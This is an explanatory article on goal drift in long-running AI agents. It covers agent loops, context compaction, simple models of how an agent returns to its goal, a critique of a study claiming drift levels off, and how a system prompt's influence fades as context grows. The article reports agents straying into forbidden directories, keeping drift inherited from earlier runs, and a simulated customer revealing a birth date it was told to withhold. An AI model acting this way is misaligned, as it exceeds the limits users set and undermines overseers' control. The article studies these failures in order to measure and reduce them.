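# What returns a long-running AI agent to its task: the system prompt, reminders, context compaction and resets

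## What it means for an agent to be pulled back to its goal

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads a task, takes an action such as opening a file or running a program, reads the result, and chooses the next action, until the task is complete. A run can last for hours. The user usually states the goal once, at the start, and nearly all the text added to the model's input after that comes from its own actions and their results.

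Over a long run, an agent's behavior can move away from what the person asked for, which researchers call goal drift. Several things might bring it back: the original instructions, which stay in view; reminders of the goal along the way; summaries that replace the old history; and restarts with the history wiped. It matters both how strongly each one pulls the agent back and whether it pulls toward the goal the person actually set.

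### How a run works

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for its agent software, follows a small job. A user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The model replies with a request to run the project's tests, and three fail. Its next requests are to read the faulty file and the matching test file. Then it edits the file and runs the tests again, and all three pass. The run ends when the model replies without requesting a tool. A larger job chains dozens of such requests.

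The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, does the rest, which according to Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* includes managing context, tools, prompts and control flow. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model one long prompt containing everything so far. If the model's reply asks for a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. At step 300, the model's only information about its task and progress is therefore the text in that prompt.

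The context is all the text the model can see when it chooses an action. Its size has a fixed limit, called the context window, and both the prompt and the model's reply count toward it. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill this window. Codex deals with this by compaction. When the conversation passes a certain length, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, and the run continues from there.

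The system prompt, which contains the instructions from whoever set up the agent, is at the top of the context. The user's request comes further down, and the goal of a run may be in either one. In OpenAI's format, every item also has a role that indicates how much weight it should have. System instructions rank highest and the model's own earlier messages lowest.

One reason to state the goal only once is cost. Providers store the computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuse it in the next call, up to the point where the two prompts differ. A harness that kept rewriting the top of the context would lose that saving. For this reason, Codex leaves early messages unchanged and adds a new message at the end when a setting changes mid-run. There is also no obvious need to repeat the goal, since the model processes it again before every action, which is why one might expect it to keep pulling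 the agent back. But the model also rereads its own history each time, and that history keeps growing. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes a budget of attention that every added token draws on.

### Goal drift

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal in its instructions. One of its examples is a coding agent that is told to change only certain files, complies at first, and gradually moves into forbidden directories. This could happen if a fix requires a small change in a shared file, the change breaks something elsewhere, and the agent tries to fix that too. Each edit makes sense given the one before. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says drift is hard to detect and correct in real time because it emerges from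 actions that are individually plausible.

Studying how an agent returns to its goal requires a measure of how far it has strayed, called its displacement. For the coding agent, this could be the share of recent edits that fall outside the permitted files. Arike and colleagues used a simulated investment fund in which the agent is told either to maximize profits or to minimize emissions. The two goals call for different stocks, so the agent's investments show which goal it is following. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) reuses the simulation with a score that runs from 0, when all the money is in stocks that fit the goal, to 1, when all of it is in the wrong ones. An even split scores 0.5.

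Menon and colleagues also changed the scoring to use the portfolio as it stands at each step, so an agent that corrects itself can return to a score of zero. Arike and colleagues had added up the investments over the whole evaluation, which meant that the score still included an agent's lapse after it came back to its goal.

### The simplest model of return

Let x(t) be the displacement at step t, with zero meaning that the agent is exactly on its goal. The simplest model of what happens next is

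x(t+1) = φ·x(t) + noise

The noise is a random change that averages zero and has the same typical size at every step. φ (phi) is the fraction of the current displacement that remains after one step. Subtracting x(t) from both sides of x(t+1) = φ·x(t) + noise gives the change per step, −(1 − φ)·x(t) + noise. When φ is between 0 and 1, the expected change points back toward zero and grows with the agent's distance from it. This pull is called a restoring force, and the fluctuation around a level that it produces is called mean reversion.

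With φ = 1, no force pulls the agent back. Every nudge stays in the total, so the displacement is a random walk. Because the nudges partly cancel, the spread (the standard deviation across many runs) grows without limit in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. After 100 steps, it is 10 times the spread from a single step.

With φ = 0.9, a tenth of the remaining displacement disappears at each step. After n steps, 0.9ⁿ of the original displacement is left, and half is gone when n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.9, or about 6.6 steps. The spread now has a limit, however long the run lasts. Each step multiplies the variance v by φ² and adds the noise variance σ², so v settles where v = φ²v + σ². The long-run spread is therefore σ/√(1 − φ²), or about 2.3 times the noise of one step when φ = 0.9.

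When φ is near 0, hardly any of the agent's deviation from its goal carries over to the next step, so at each step the agent is off by roughly one step's noise.

| φ | Half of a displacement is gone after | Spread after 100 steps | Long-run spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | at once | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1 step | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 steps | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 6.6 | 7.1 |
| 1 | never | 10 | no limit |

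(Spreads are multiples of the noise of one step.)

*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) draws the same contrast for motion in continuous time, where the mean-reverting version is called the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. For agents, *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) fitted the change in displacement against the current displacement in multi-turn conversations. The slopes were near −1 for two of three models, which corresponds to φ near 0.

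φ can also exceed 1. Displacement then feeds on itself, and at φ = 1.05 it doubles in about 14 steps. This is a real possibility for language models. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a self-conditioning effect, in which a model that sees its own past errors in the context goes on to make more of them. Performance improved, and lasted for more steps, when the experimenters kept only the most recent turns in view. Their task did not depend on anything earlier, so the deletion cost nothing. Most real tasks are less convenient.

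The model is crude, and two of its weaknesses matter when interpreting experiments. First, a weak pull is hard to distinguish from no pull over short runs. After 10 steps, the spread is 3.0 for φ = 0.99 and 3.2 for a random walk. Second, most measures of displacement are bounded. A score between 0 and 1 has to stop rising eventually, so a curve that levels off is not by itself evidence of a restoring force.

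### Four ways of staying on task

A continuous pull toward the goal would explain why an agent is still doing what its user asked after three hours. At every step, the stated goal would lead the agent to correct some of its accumulated displacement, and φ would stay below 1.

Reminders could give much the same result without any continuous pull. In a pure random walk with a reminder every 20 steps that halves the displacement, the long-run spread rises to about 5.2 times the noise of one step just before each reminder and drops to about 2.6 times just after it. A steady pull that removes half of a displacement over 20 steps holds the spread at about 3.9 times that noise. The two are hard to tell apart when averaged over a whole run, but they differ step by step because, with reminders alone, the displacement grows again right after each reminder.

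A reset is more drastic because the harness throws the context away and starts again from the original instructions, however far the agent had drifted. With a reset every 25 steps, even a random walk never spreads beyond 5. The harness has discarded the run that went astray, and the agent has not corrected its own course. That run's changes to files and databases remain. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) separates the agent's record, meaning the history it reads, from the world its actions have changed, and editing the record does not undo those changes.

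An agent that stays on task may also never have been pushed off it. A ball in a bowl and a ball on a flat table both stay put if left alone, but only the one in the bowl rolls back after a push. Arike and colleagues suspect something similar in their own results. An agent under pressure to change course can stay on it by repeating the sort of action that already fills its context. This is closer to habit than to loyalty to the goal, and it would keep the agent just as firmly on a wrong course. In the model, it corresponds to φ near 1 with very little noise. The results of Menon and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. All but one of their models stayed at or near zero drift through 30 steps of messages that favored the opposite goal, yet some of them kept drifting when they took over a run that had already gone wrong.

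### What the agent returns to

So far the pull has led to zero, the original goal. It need not. A slightly longer equation allows for another destination:

x(t+1) = m + φ·(x(t) − m) + noise

Here m is the agent's reference point, the level it returns to, and φ still sets how fast it returns, independently of m. With φ = 0.5 and m = 0, the agent quickly returns to its assigned goal. If m is 4 instead, it returns just as quickly to a point four units from that goal. Its behavior is then steady and shows no sign of trouble, and a stronger pull would only keep it closer to the wrong point.

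Summarizing a conversation can change an agent's goal. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a payment bug without changing anything outside one folder, but a summary made halfway through the run mentions only the bug. If the agent then follows the summary faithfully, comparing its actions with the summary will show no drift, even if it has edited files outside the folder. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be lost in compaction, and advises users to put lasting rules in a file that the software inserts again with every request.

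The system prompt can also change during a task. In one experiment, Menon and colleagues let a model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with the old one. The models that switched were pulled more strongly toward the system prompt, which is what an operator wants when the change is legitimate. If the prompt had been changed by mistake, the same pull would have led them away from their original goal.

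### Displacing an agent on purpose

The clearest test of whether an agent is pulled back to its goal is to push it off the goal and watch what it does, since an undisturbed run doesn't show whether there is a pull. If many runs start at a displacement of 10, with φ = 0.9 and the original goal as the reference point, the equation predicts that their average displacement will fall to 9, then 8.1, then 7.3, and on toward zero. In a random walk, the average stays at 10, and if errors lead to more errors, it rises. The speed of the fall shows how strong the pull is, and the level at which the average settles is the reference point. For the test to measure this pull cleanly, the original instructions must stay in the context and nobody can remind the agent of them during the test.

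Researchers have used several methods to push agents off course. Menon and colleagues let a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, drift for 30 steps, then had another model continue from its history for 10 more. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, studied agents that operate a computer through mouse and keyboard. They replayed a successful run up to a chosen step, steered it into an error and then handed control to the agent. Agents rarely restored the earlier state unasked, but did so more than ten times as often under an explicit recovery procedure, so an agent that can return won't necessarily do so on its own. Pakhomov and colleagues froze an agent in the middle of a task, together with the exact state of its world, so that they could restart from that point repeatedly and change only the history or only the world.

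Researchers can also study agents that go wrong by themselves. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) did this with 2,230 runs by agents that work through a graphical interface. Among similar runs, agents that got back on path within three decisions finished the task more often than those that did not. But some errors are easier to recover from than others, and the easier ones probably also do less damage to the rest of the job. The comparison could not control for this. An experimenter who deliberately diverts agents from the task can avoid the problem by diverting them all in the same way.

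One good step is weak evidence that an agent has returned to its task, so scoring has to follow the agent for longer. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) defines drift as beginning at the step after which the run no longer matches any faithful way of doing the task. An agent can still look on task for a while after that, for instance when an attacker's task needs the same database query as the real one. Even an agent that does return may not finish the task. In *How GUI Agents Fail*, only 408 of the 1,301 runs that recovered from every observed deviation completed the task.

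A weakness of the handover design is that the agent under test inherits a history that another model wrote, and it may treat that history differently from its own. An agent that has drifted by itself has been reading its own messages, and Menon and colleagues suspected that models might be more inclined to drift after doing so.

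## Measurements of drift that levels off

Dongre and colleagues argued in 2025 that drift levels off during a long conversation, rather than building up as researchers often assume, because a restoring force keeps returning the model to a stable distance from its goal. They recorded the distance from a reference at every turn and inferred the force from how that distance fluctuated. They did not push models off course and time their return, so their claim depends on whether fluctuations can reveal a restoring force.

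### How they measured distance

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then choosing one. Dongre and colleagues compared a test model's probabilities with those of a stronger model, GPT-4.1, at the same point in the same conversation. Their measure, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, takes the logarithm of the test model's probability divided by GPT-4.1's for each possible token, then averages these logarithms, weighted by the test model's probabilities. For example, if there are only two possible tokens, and the test model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while GPT-4.1 gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.9·ln(1.8) + 0.1·ln(0.2), or about 0.37. Identical probabilities score zero. The score has no upper limit, so a curve that levels off has not reached the top of the scale.

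The study gave GPT-4.1 the original goal and the whole conversation, and used it as a stand-in for a model that still follows the goal, but did not treat it as ground truth. As a check, the study also scored how similar in meaning the two models' replies were, and used OpenAI's o1 to rate from 1 to 5 how well the test model's replies fit the goal.

Part of this divergence reflects style rather than drift, because two models phrase things differently even when both are on task. The divergence can also understate drift, because GPT-4.1 read the test model's earlier replies. If those replies had led the conversation away from the goal and GPT-4.1 went along, the divergence would be small even though both models had drifted. Menon and colleagues found that agents often adopt the drift in a history they inherit.

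### The equation and its bound

Dongre and colleagues describe the divergence D at turn t with the equation

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

Here g is the systematic tendency to rise or fall from the current level, η is a random change no larger than ε, and δ is the effect of a reminder, which is zero on turns without one. The equilibrium D\* is the level at which the expected change is zero. If g is a straight line that slopes down through D\*, but not too steeply, this is the mean-reverting equation with D\* as its reference point.

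From this they derive a limit on how far the divergence can be from its equilibrium:

|D(t) − D\*| ≤ λᵗ·|D(0) − D\*| + (ε − δ̄)/(1 − λ)

λ is a number between 0 and 1, and δ̄ is the average strength of the reminders. Without reminders, the initial gap shrinks by the factor λ each turn and leaves a wobble of at most ε/(1 − λ). But a λ below 1 already means that gaps shrink, so the derivation assumes a restoring force and cannot be evidence for one.

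The formula fails when reminders are strong. For λ = 0.5, ε = 1 and δ̄ = 2, the right-hand side approaches −2, but a distance cannot be negative. In a correct formula, reminders would lower D\* by δ̄/(1 − λ) and leave the wobble around it unchanged. The paper presents the bound as illustrative, and its measurements do not depend on the bound.

### Rewriting a passage and playing a customer

In the first task, the system prompt required the model to rewrite a passage at every turn as exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and 100 to 200 words. From the second turn on, the user made requests that conflicted with these rules, first for a slightly more conversational style, then for a personal anecdote, and then more insistently for informality. The conversation lasted eight turns. In a second version, the experimenters restated the rules at turns 3 and 6.

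In one published example, models wrote a passage on photosynthesis with a tighter limit of 130 words. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, wrote 118 words at first, then 170, then 160. A reminder at turn 4 brought it back to 125. GPT-4.1 stayed between 110 and 120 throughout. Llama had been over the limit for only two turns when the reminder came, so the example doesn't show whether it would have returned to the limit without it.

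The other task used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests from customers of a shop or an airline. A second language model plays the customer, with a goal and a personality. Dongre and colleagues studied drift in this simulated customer and held the agent's responses fixed. In one conversation, the customer revealed a date of birth despite instructions not to. The researchers again compared runs with and without reminders, this time giving the reminders at turns 4 and 7. In both tasks, they tested Llama 3.1 8B, the larger Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's small Qwen2-7B.

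### The fitted slopes

To look for a restoring force, the authors fitted a straight line to the change in divergence from each turn to the next:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b·D(t) + noise

A negative b means a high divergence tends to fall on the next turn and a low one tends to rise. The estimated equilibrium is −a/b. In the notation of the simple model of return, b is −(1 − φ), so φ = 1 + b.

The published fits cover GPT-4.1, measured against itself, and the two Llama models, but not Qwen. The equilibria match the levels in the rewriting task, where Llama 70B hovered around 15, not those on τ-bench, where it averaged about 7.

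| Model | Condition | Slope b | φ = 1 + b | Equilibrium | R² | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | no reminders | −0.957 | 0.04 | 1.8 | 0.49 | −0.32 |
| GPT-4.1 | reminders | −1.250 | −0.25 | 0.6 | 0.63 | −0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no reminders | −1.049 | −0.05 | 14.8 | 0.49 | −0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | reminders | −1.007 | −0.01 | 15.7 | 0.28 | −0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no reminders | −1.432 | −0.43 | 20.4 | 0.72 | −0.89 |
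| Llama 3.1 8B | reminders | −2.444 | −1.44 | 17.6 | 0.54 | −0.82 |
| *Independent noise* | | *−1* | *0* | *the average* | *0.50* | *−0.69* |

(R² is the share of the variation in the changes that the line accounts for. The rank correlation is between the level and the change that follows. The last row is the theoretical result for normally distributed noise.)

All six slopes are negative, and the paper reports that they stay negative within their confidence intervals. It interprets this as a sign of restoring dynamics.

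### What noise alone would produce

When someone rolls a die repeatedly, the roll after a six is 2.5 lower on average, and the roll after a one is 2.5 higher. A line fitted to these changes, plotted against the roll before each change, has a slope of −1. Nothing pulls the die toward 3.5. The slope is −1 because each roll is independent of the one before.

The same holds for any series of independent values with variance s². D(t+1) is independent of D(t), so the covariance between the change D(t+1) − D(t) and the level D(t) is −s². Dividing by the variance of the level, s², gives a slope of −1. The change has variance 2s², so its correlation with the level is −s²/(s·√2·s) = −1/√2, or about −0.71, and R² is 0.5. The fitted "equilibrium" is the average of the series.

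The published figures are close to what noise would give. Without reminders, GPT-4.1 and Llama 70B have slopes of −0.957 and −1.049, and both have an R² of 0.494, which corresponds to a correlation of −0.70. The average R² of all six fits is 0.53. Dongre and colleagues cite rank correlations below −0.7 as further support for a restoring force, but two of the six are weaker than −0.7, and the average of −0.70 is also about what noise would give.

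GPT-4.1's row is the most informative because it compares the model with itself, so it should show no drift. The reported divergence of GPT-4.1 from itself is under 0.05, so the fitted equilibrium of 1.8 can hardly reflect drift away from GPT-4.1. Yet the slope is as close to −1 as Llama 70B's. Since the test finds a "restoring force" even when there is no drift to correct, it cannot establish that one exists in other models.

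Each fit also uses very little data, apparently just seven points. Every published rank correlation is a multiple of 1/28, as it would be with seven points, and eight turns give seven changes. Each line therefore seems to be fitted to a single curve, probably an average over conversations. Averaging hides individual conversations that drifted and came back, which are the ones that would show a pull. With seven points, the standard errors of the slopes range from about 0.4 to 1.0, and all six slopes are within one and a half standard errors of −1. Even a random walk would usually produce a negative slope in a series this short.

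Taken literally, the slope of −2.444 implies a φ of −1.44, which means the deviation from equilibrium would switch sign and grow by 44 percent each turn. After seven turns it would be 13 times its original size, and the divergence would soon have to fall below zero, which is impossible. The slope is more likely a noisy estimate, made worse by reminders that lowered the divergence at two of the eight turns.

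A φ near 0 could also come from an extremely strong pull that removes every deviation within one turn. The slopes are equally compatible with this and with a model that was never lastingly displaced. They also don't rule out slow drift hidden by noise. If a fifth of the variance came from a displacement with φ = 0.9 and the rest from noise, the slope would be −0.82, well within the uncertainty.

The data support the claim that divergence did not accumulate over eight turns, but they do not show that a force was counteracting a lasting shift. A better design would measure the noise separately. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how confident models are in their answers, asked some questions five times, each time in a new conversation. The variation among those answers is noise, and only variation beyond it in a continuing conversation counts as drift.

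### What the reminders changed

On τ-bench, the reminders lowered divergence for all three models and raised the judge's scores by more.

| Simulated customer | KL divergence, without → with reminders | Judge score (1–5), without → with reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 → 5.39 (−7%) | 2.84 → 3.30 (+16%) |
| Qwen2-7B | 6.82 → 6.38 (−6%) | 2.86 → 3.38 (+18%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 → 6.07 (−12%) | 2.69 → 3.42 (+27%) |

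These averages include the three turns before the first reminder, so they probably understate the effect on later turns. The paper also mentions reductions of up to 30 percent. That figure matches a separate table on a different KL scale, in which Llama 8B's divergence falls from 0.42 to 0.29.

The gain in judge scores is the better evidence that reminders helped, because the judge rated each reply against the customer's goal. But the judge was also given GPT-4.1's reply as a model answer, so its scores were not a fully independent check. With reminders, the replies' similarity in meaning to GPT-4.1's hardly changed, falling by 3 and 1 percent for the two small models and rising by 2 percent for Llama 70B.

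The results for the rewriting task are more mixed. The equilibrium fell by 14 percent for Llama 8B and from 1.8 to 0.6 for GPT-4.1, but it rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama 70B, although the paper describes a consistent downward shift. With so few turns, none of these shifts is strong evidence on its own.

If φ is near 0, a reminder that corrected only the current deviation would make no difference one turn later. A lasting improvement would mean the reminder had changed the level around which the model fluctuates, which is plausible for text that stays in the context. On τ-bench, divergence usually dropped right after a reminder, but in some cases it later rose again.

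### How far the authors' case goes

Dongre and colleagues make a reasonable case against the belief that divergence must grow as a conversation gets longer, though they say they are offering a way to interpret their observations, not a universal proof. In the rewriting task, divergence did not climb even though the pressure to break the rules increased each turn. On τ-bench, divergence stayed within a narrow band, and the judge's ratings held steady or improved slightly.

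They acknowledge that GPT-4.1 is an imperfect reference, that another one could give different estimates, and that they tested few models and domains and only simple reminders. For agents that work for hours, the test setting is a larger limitation. The test models date from 2024, two of them are small, and on τ-bench they played customers while another model acted as the agent. Eight turns is also a tiny fraction of a long run.

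### Longer runs and other measures

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) fitted the continuous-time version of the mean-reverting equation to 12-turn sessions in which models gave financial advice, with 30 sessions each for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3. Here the experimenter supplied the pull through a system prompt that listed the rules, a second model that checked every reply, and software that prompted the agent again when it broke one of the less serious rules. The drift score, from 0 to 1, combined broken rules with changes in the pattern of the agent's actions.

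Bhardwaj takes the fits, which had an R² between 0.49 and 0.75, as confirmation of mean reversion, but the curves suggest otherwise. A mean-reverting process that starts below its equilibrium rises fastest at the beginning and then flattens. GPT-5.2's score instead stayed around 0.083 for eight turns and then rose to 0.169 by turn 12, and the other three models also drifted upward in the second half. The highest score for any model was 0.264, so drift was limited over 12 turns, but it had not visibly leveled off. Sessions without the rules received no drift score, so there is no baseline for the sessions that enforced them.

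Much longer runs do show a plateau, though the measurement concerns the agent's manner and not its goal. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, collected 57 real agent sessions, mostly coding work, ranging from 28 to 2,484 user turns. The session they studied most closely had 9,643 agent steps. At checkpoints, they copied the context and asked the agent an unrelated question in the copy, such as what its favorite programming language was. They scored how far the answer departed from an AI assistant's usual guarded manner, compared with answers given after meaningless filler of the same length.

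The departure was present at the first checkpoint and then shrank by 0.041 on a scale from 0 to 3. Each session's average departure fell between −0.13 and +0.36, and no session had a detectable trend. A restoring force common to all sessions should have brought them toward the same level. More likely, each session's history set its own level early on, although a displacement that barely fades (φ near 1, with little noise) would look the same. The levels are uncertain, because even the sign of the average departure depended on which model judged it.

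Drift may level off because the input stays similar. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked three models through conversations of up to 15 turns, using their internal activations to place them on a scale between the usual assistant character and other personas. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in a model's position on this scale, but only 10 percent of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. The paper concluded that a model's position depended mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position. This pattern is consistent with φ near 0 and a reference point that changes with the user's messages. The models stayed close to their usual character in conversations about coding, and moved well away from it when users discussed emotional problems or the nature of AI.

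*AMEL* (2026) studies how earlier verdicts in a conversation affect a model's next one, and links its results to the equilibria of Dongre and colleagues. The experiment placed 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier judgments in the context. In some conditions, 90 percent of them were "yes" or 90 percent were "no". The bias did not grow with longer histories. That fits an equilibrium, but the curve would also be flat if the influence had reached full strength after five judgments and nothing was pulling the model back.

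Whether a process settles can also depend on the instruction. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025), a model transformed a sentence and then repeatedly transformed its own output, for 50 steps. The text settled within 20 to 30 steps with one prompt but showed no sign of converging with another. An eight-turn experiment would have ended before the first loop settled. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), pairs of models talking to each other kept moving away from their opening topic.

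*Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) found losses that did build up over eight turns, the same number that Dongre and colleagues used. Six models revised code as the requirements changed, and the researchers measured how much of the previously working behavior still worked. Every model's score trended downward and finished below its starting point, with most of the loss in the early turns. Scores fell even on tasks that a model had solved perfectly at the first turn. A model writes each reply anew, but a bug it introduces at turn 3 is still in the code at turn 8 unless something prompts a fix. A coding agent's replies could therefore stay at a constant distance from the goal while the damage in its files grows.

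## How the system prompt loses influence as the context grows

A goal stated in the system prompt may pull an agent less strongly at step 1,000 than at step 10, though this pull is assumed to be constant in the simple model of return. The prompt stays the same length while the text after it grows, and the language model has to spread its attention over all of it. The weakening of a fixed instruction as text builds up after it is called instruction dilution. The prompt's share of the context is easy to calculate, but its influence on trained models follows that share only loosely.

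### How attention spreads over a growing context

The models that run agents are transformers, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one through a mechanism called attention. At each position, the model gives every token so far a relevance score, s, and converts the scores into weights:

a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

Here a_j is the weight on token j. The sum runs over all tokens up to the current one, so the weights add up to 1. The model multiplies a vector (a list of numbers) from each token by that token's weight and adds the results. It does this in every layer, in many parallel units called attention heads.

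Because the attention weights add up to 1, any weight on a new token leaves less for the others. If all scores are equal, which is called uniform attention, each token in a prompt of P tokens followed by t more gets a weight of 1/(P + t), and the whole prompt gets P/(P + t). A 2,000-token system prompt then gets 50 percent of the attention after another 2,000 tokens, 10 percent after 18,000 and 1 percent after 198,000.

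In *ProgramDistill* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the typical prompt was 47,500 tokens long on the shallowest tasks and 107,500 on the deepest. If attention were spread evenly over all tokens, a 2,000-token system prompt would get about 4 percent of it in the first case and 2 percent in the second.

But trained models don't attend uniformly. If every prompt token scores higher than the other tokens by an amount g, the prompt's share of attention becomes P·e^g/(P·e^g + t). To hold half of the attention after 198,000 other tokens, a 2,000-token prompt needs e^g = 99, or g ≈ 4.6. That gap is well within a trained model's range. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) found that the highest and lowest scores at a position typically differed by 17 to 18 in the early layers of a small trained model.

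A fixed advantage only postpones the decline. With g = 4.6, the prompt's share drops from 50 percent to 9 percent if the text after it grows another tenfold. To keep its share constant, the prompt would need an advantage that grows with the logarithm of t. But scores depend on content, so a head that responds to instructions can also give thousands of lines of test output such low scores that they take little attention from the prompt.

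Developers can train a model to keep following instructions as the context grows. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training conversations in which a simulated user introduces, activates or revises an instruction at chosen turns. Other training tasks require the model to retain its instructions while it gathers missing information and calls tools. How much influence a system prompt loses therefore has to be measured for each model.

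### Drift within eight rounds

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made the first measurements in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to always reply in French. To test the chatbot at a given round, they replaced its partner's message with a test question and had a short program score the answer from 0 to 1. For the French instruction, the score was the estimated probability that the answer was in French.

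Over 200 conversations with LLaMA2-chat-70B, adherence to the system prompt fell substantially within eight rounds. The chatbot also gradually took on the instructions in its conversation partner's system prompt. Li and colleagues repeated the test with the partner's system prompt left empty and concluded that the partner's instructions had not caused the drift.

They then tracked how much of a smaller model's attention went to its system prompt, using LLaMA2-7B in 12 conversations. The prompt's share stayed nearly flat while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between replies, after the partner's text was added. If the model had attended equally to every token, the share would have fallen smoothly with each new one, whoever wrote it.

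Li and colleagues explain this loss of influence geometrically. The vectors that represent tokens tend to lie in a narrow cone. In a simplified transformer, text that the model generates stays inside the cone set by its prompt, because attention only forms weighted sums of vectors already there. Text from outside the model can add vectors that point in new directions and widen the cone. If this carries over to agents, tool results would lower attention to the system prompt the most, since they too come from outside the model. However, Li and colleagues tested only chat, and the attention pattern they published is from one of the model's 1,024 heads.

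If lost attention causes the drift, restoring it should help. Li and colleagues proposed split-softmax, which replaces the prompt's share of attention, π, with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and scales down the other weights so the total remains 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 4 percent becomes 20 percent.

They compared it with two alternatives. One repeats the system prompt before some or all of the user's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. All three methods reduced the model's general ability, so the experimenters compared them at equal drops in score on MMLU, a standard knowledge test.

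In 16-turn conversations, split-softmax kept the model at least as close to its instructions as the alternatives did for the same loss. The methods differed in when they worked best:

- Classifier-free guidance was very effective in the first round but did not hold up in longer conversations.
- Split-softmax did better than repetition early in the conversation.
- Repetition did better than split-softmax in the later turns, although it used up a substantial part of the context window.

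For an agent that works for hours, the later turns matter most. But the comparison used only five system prompts and a single model.

*HIPO* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) retested split-softmax on five newer models with up to 8 billion parameters. When the user's request conflicted with the system prompt, compliance scores rose by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 for four of the models and fell by 0.06 for the fifth. This is a poor result, but the tests didn't quite match the situation the method was designed for. They put a single user prompt after the system prompt, so there was no long conversation to dilute the system prompt's influence.

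### The prompt's trace inside the model

Xiang looked for the prompt's influence in the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes at every position and layer. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed each with the same human-written text, and measured how far apart the hidden states were along that text. Since the text was identical, any remaining difference had to come from the prompts.

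All five models were small. The three Pythia models had 160 million to 1 billion parameters, and the two Qwen2.5 models had 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion. The text after the prompt was at most about 2,000 tokens long. The prompts taken from public texts averaged about 26 tokens. Some pairs of prompts differed in one word, while others were paraphrases, translations or unrelated sentences.

Beyond the first layers of the trained models, the difference shrank roughly as t to the power −0.55 to −0.7. After ten times as much text, between a fifth and just over a quarter of it was left, whereas pure dilution, which goes as 1/t, would leave a tenth. How much the two prompts differed affected the size of this difference but hardly affected how fast it shrank. In the last layer of the smallest Pythia model, the exponent was 0.69 for a one-word change and 0.70 for two unrelated sentences.

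Training made the networks lose the trace of the prompt faster. Untrained networks with random weights lost it more slowly, with exponents of about 0.2 to 0.5. Xiang attributes this slower loss to relay, in which later tokens absorb information about the prompt and pass it on. In the untrained 160-million-parameter Pythia, relay accounted for 73 to 97 percent of the trace that remained late in the text, in every layer examined after the first. Relay began to lose information within roughly the first billion tokens of training.

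Xiang also proved a limit on the trace. Under two technical conditions, the difference in the final layer of a model with L layers is at most

C · P · (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

where C depends on the model but not on t. The proof starts from dilution. If Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores, no token can get more than e^Δ times the average weight, so the prompt's share is at most P·e^Δ/(P + t). Relay in later layers slows the decline, but each additional layer contributes at most one factor of ln t. For any fixed text, the prompt's influence on the next token therefore disappears eventually.

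The theorem's bound becomes informative only when t is much larger than P·e^Δ. With Δ = 17, e^Δ is about 24 million, so even a 26-token prompt would need well over 600 million tokens after it for the bound to be informative. In deeper layers, the gap is larger still. The theorem therefore neither predicts nor contradicts exponents measured over 2,000 tokens, and it doesn't imply that a trained model must lose track of its system prompt within any run that fits in a context window.

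The theorem also leaves out the influence a prompt has through the text the model writes in response. Xiang let models write freely and tested whether a simple classifier could identify the prompt from the text they produced 512 tokens later. The classifier could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre, but it could still identify the prompt's language 81 to 84 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. A model that starts in French keeps writing in French because it reads its own earlier French text.

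An agent's goal could persist in the same way, because the history is full of work toward it. The agent would then be following its history, so if the history drifted from the goal, the agent would too. This would explain why some of the models Menon and colleagues tested kept drifting when they were given the history of a run that had already drifted.

### Canceling the dilution

To test whether dilution causes the fading, Xiang added a bonus to the attention scores of the prompt's tokens. The bonus was the logarithm of the ratio of the current context length to the prompt length. If all scores are otherwise equal, the prompt's share of attention then settles near one half instead of falling in inverse proportion to the context length.

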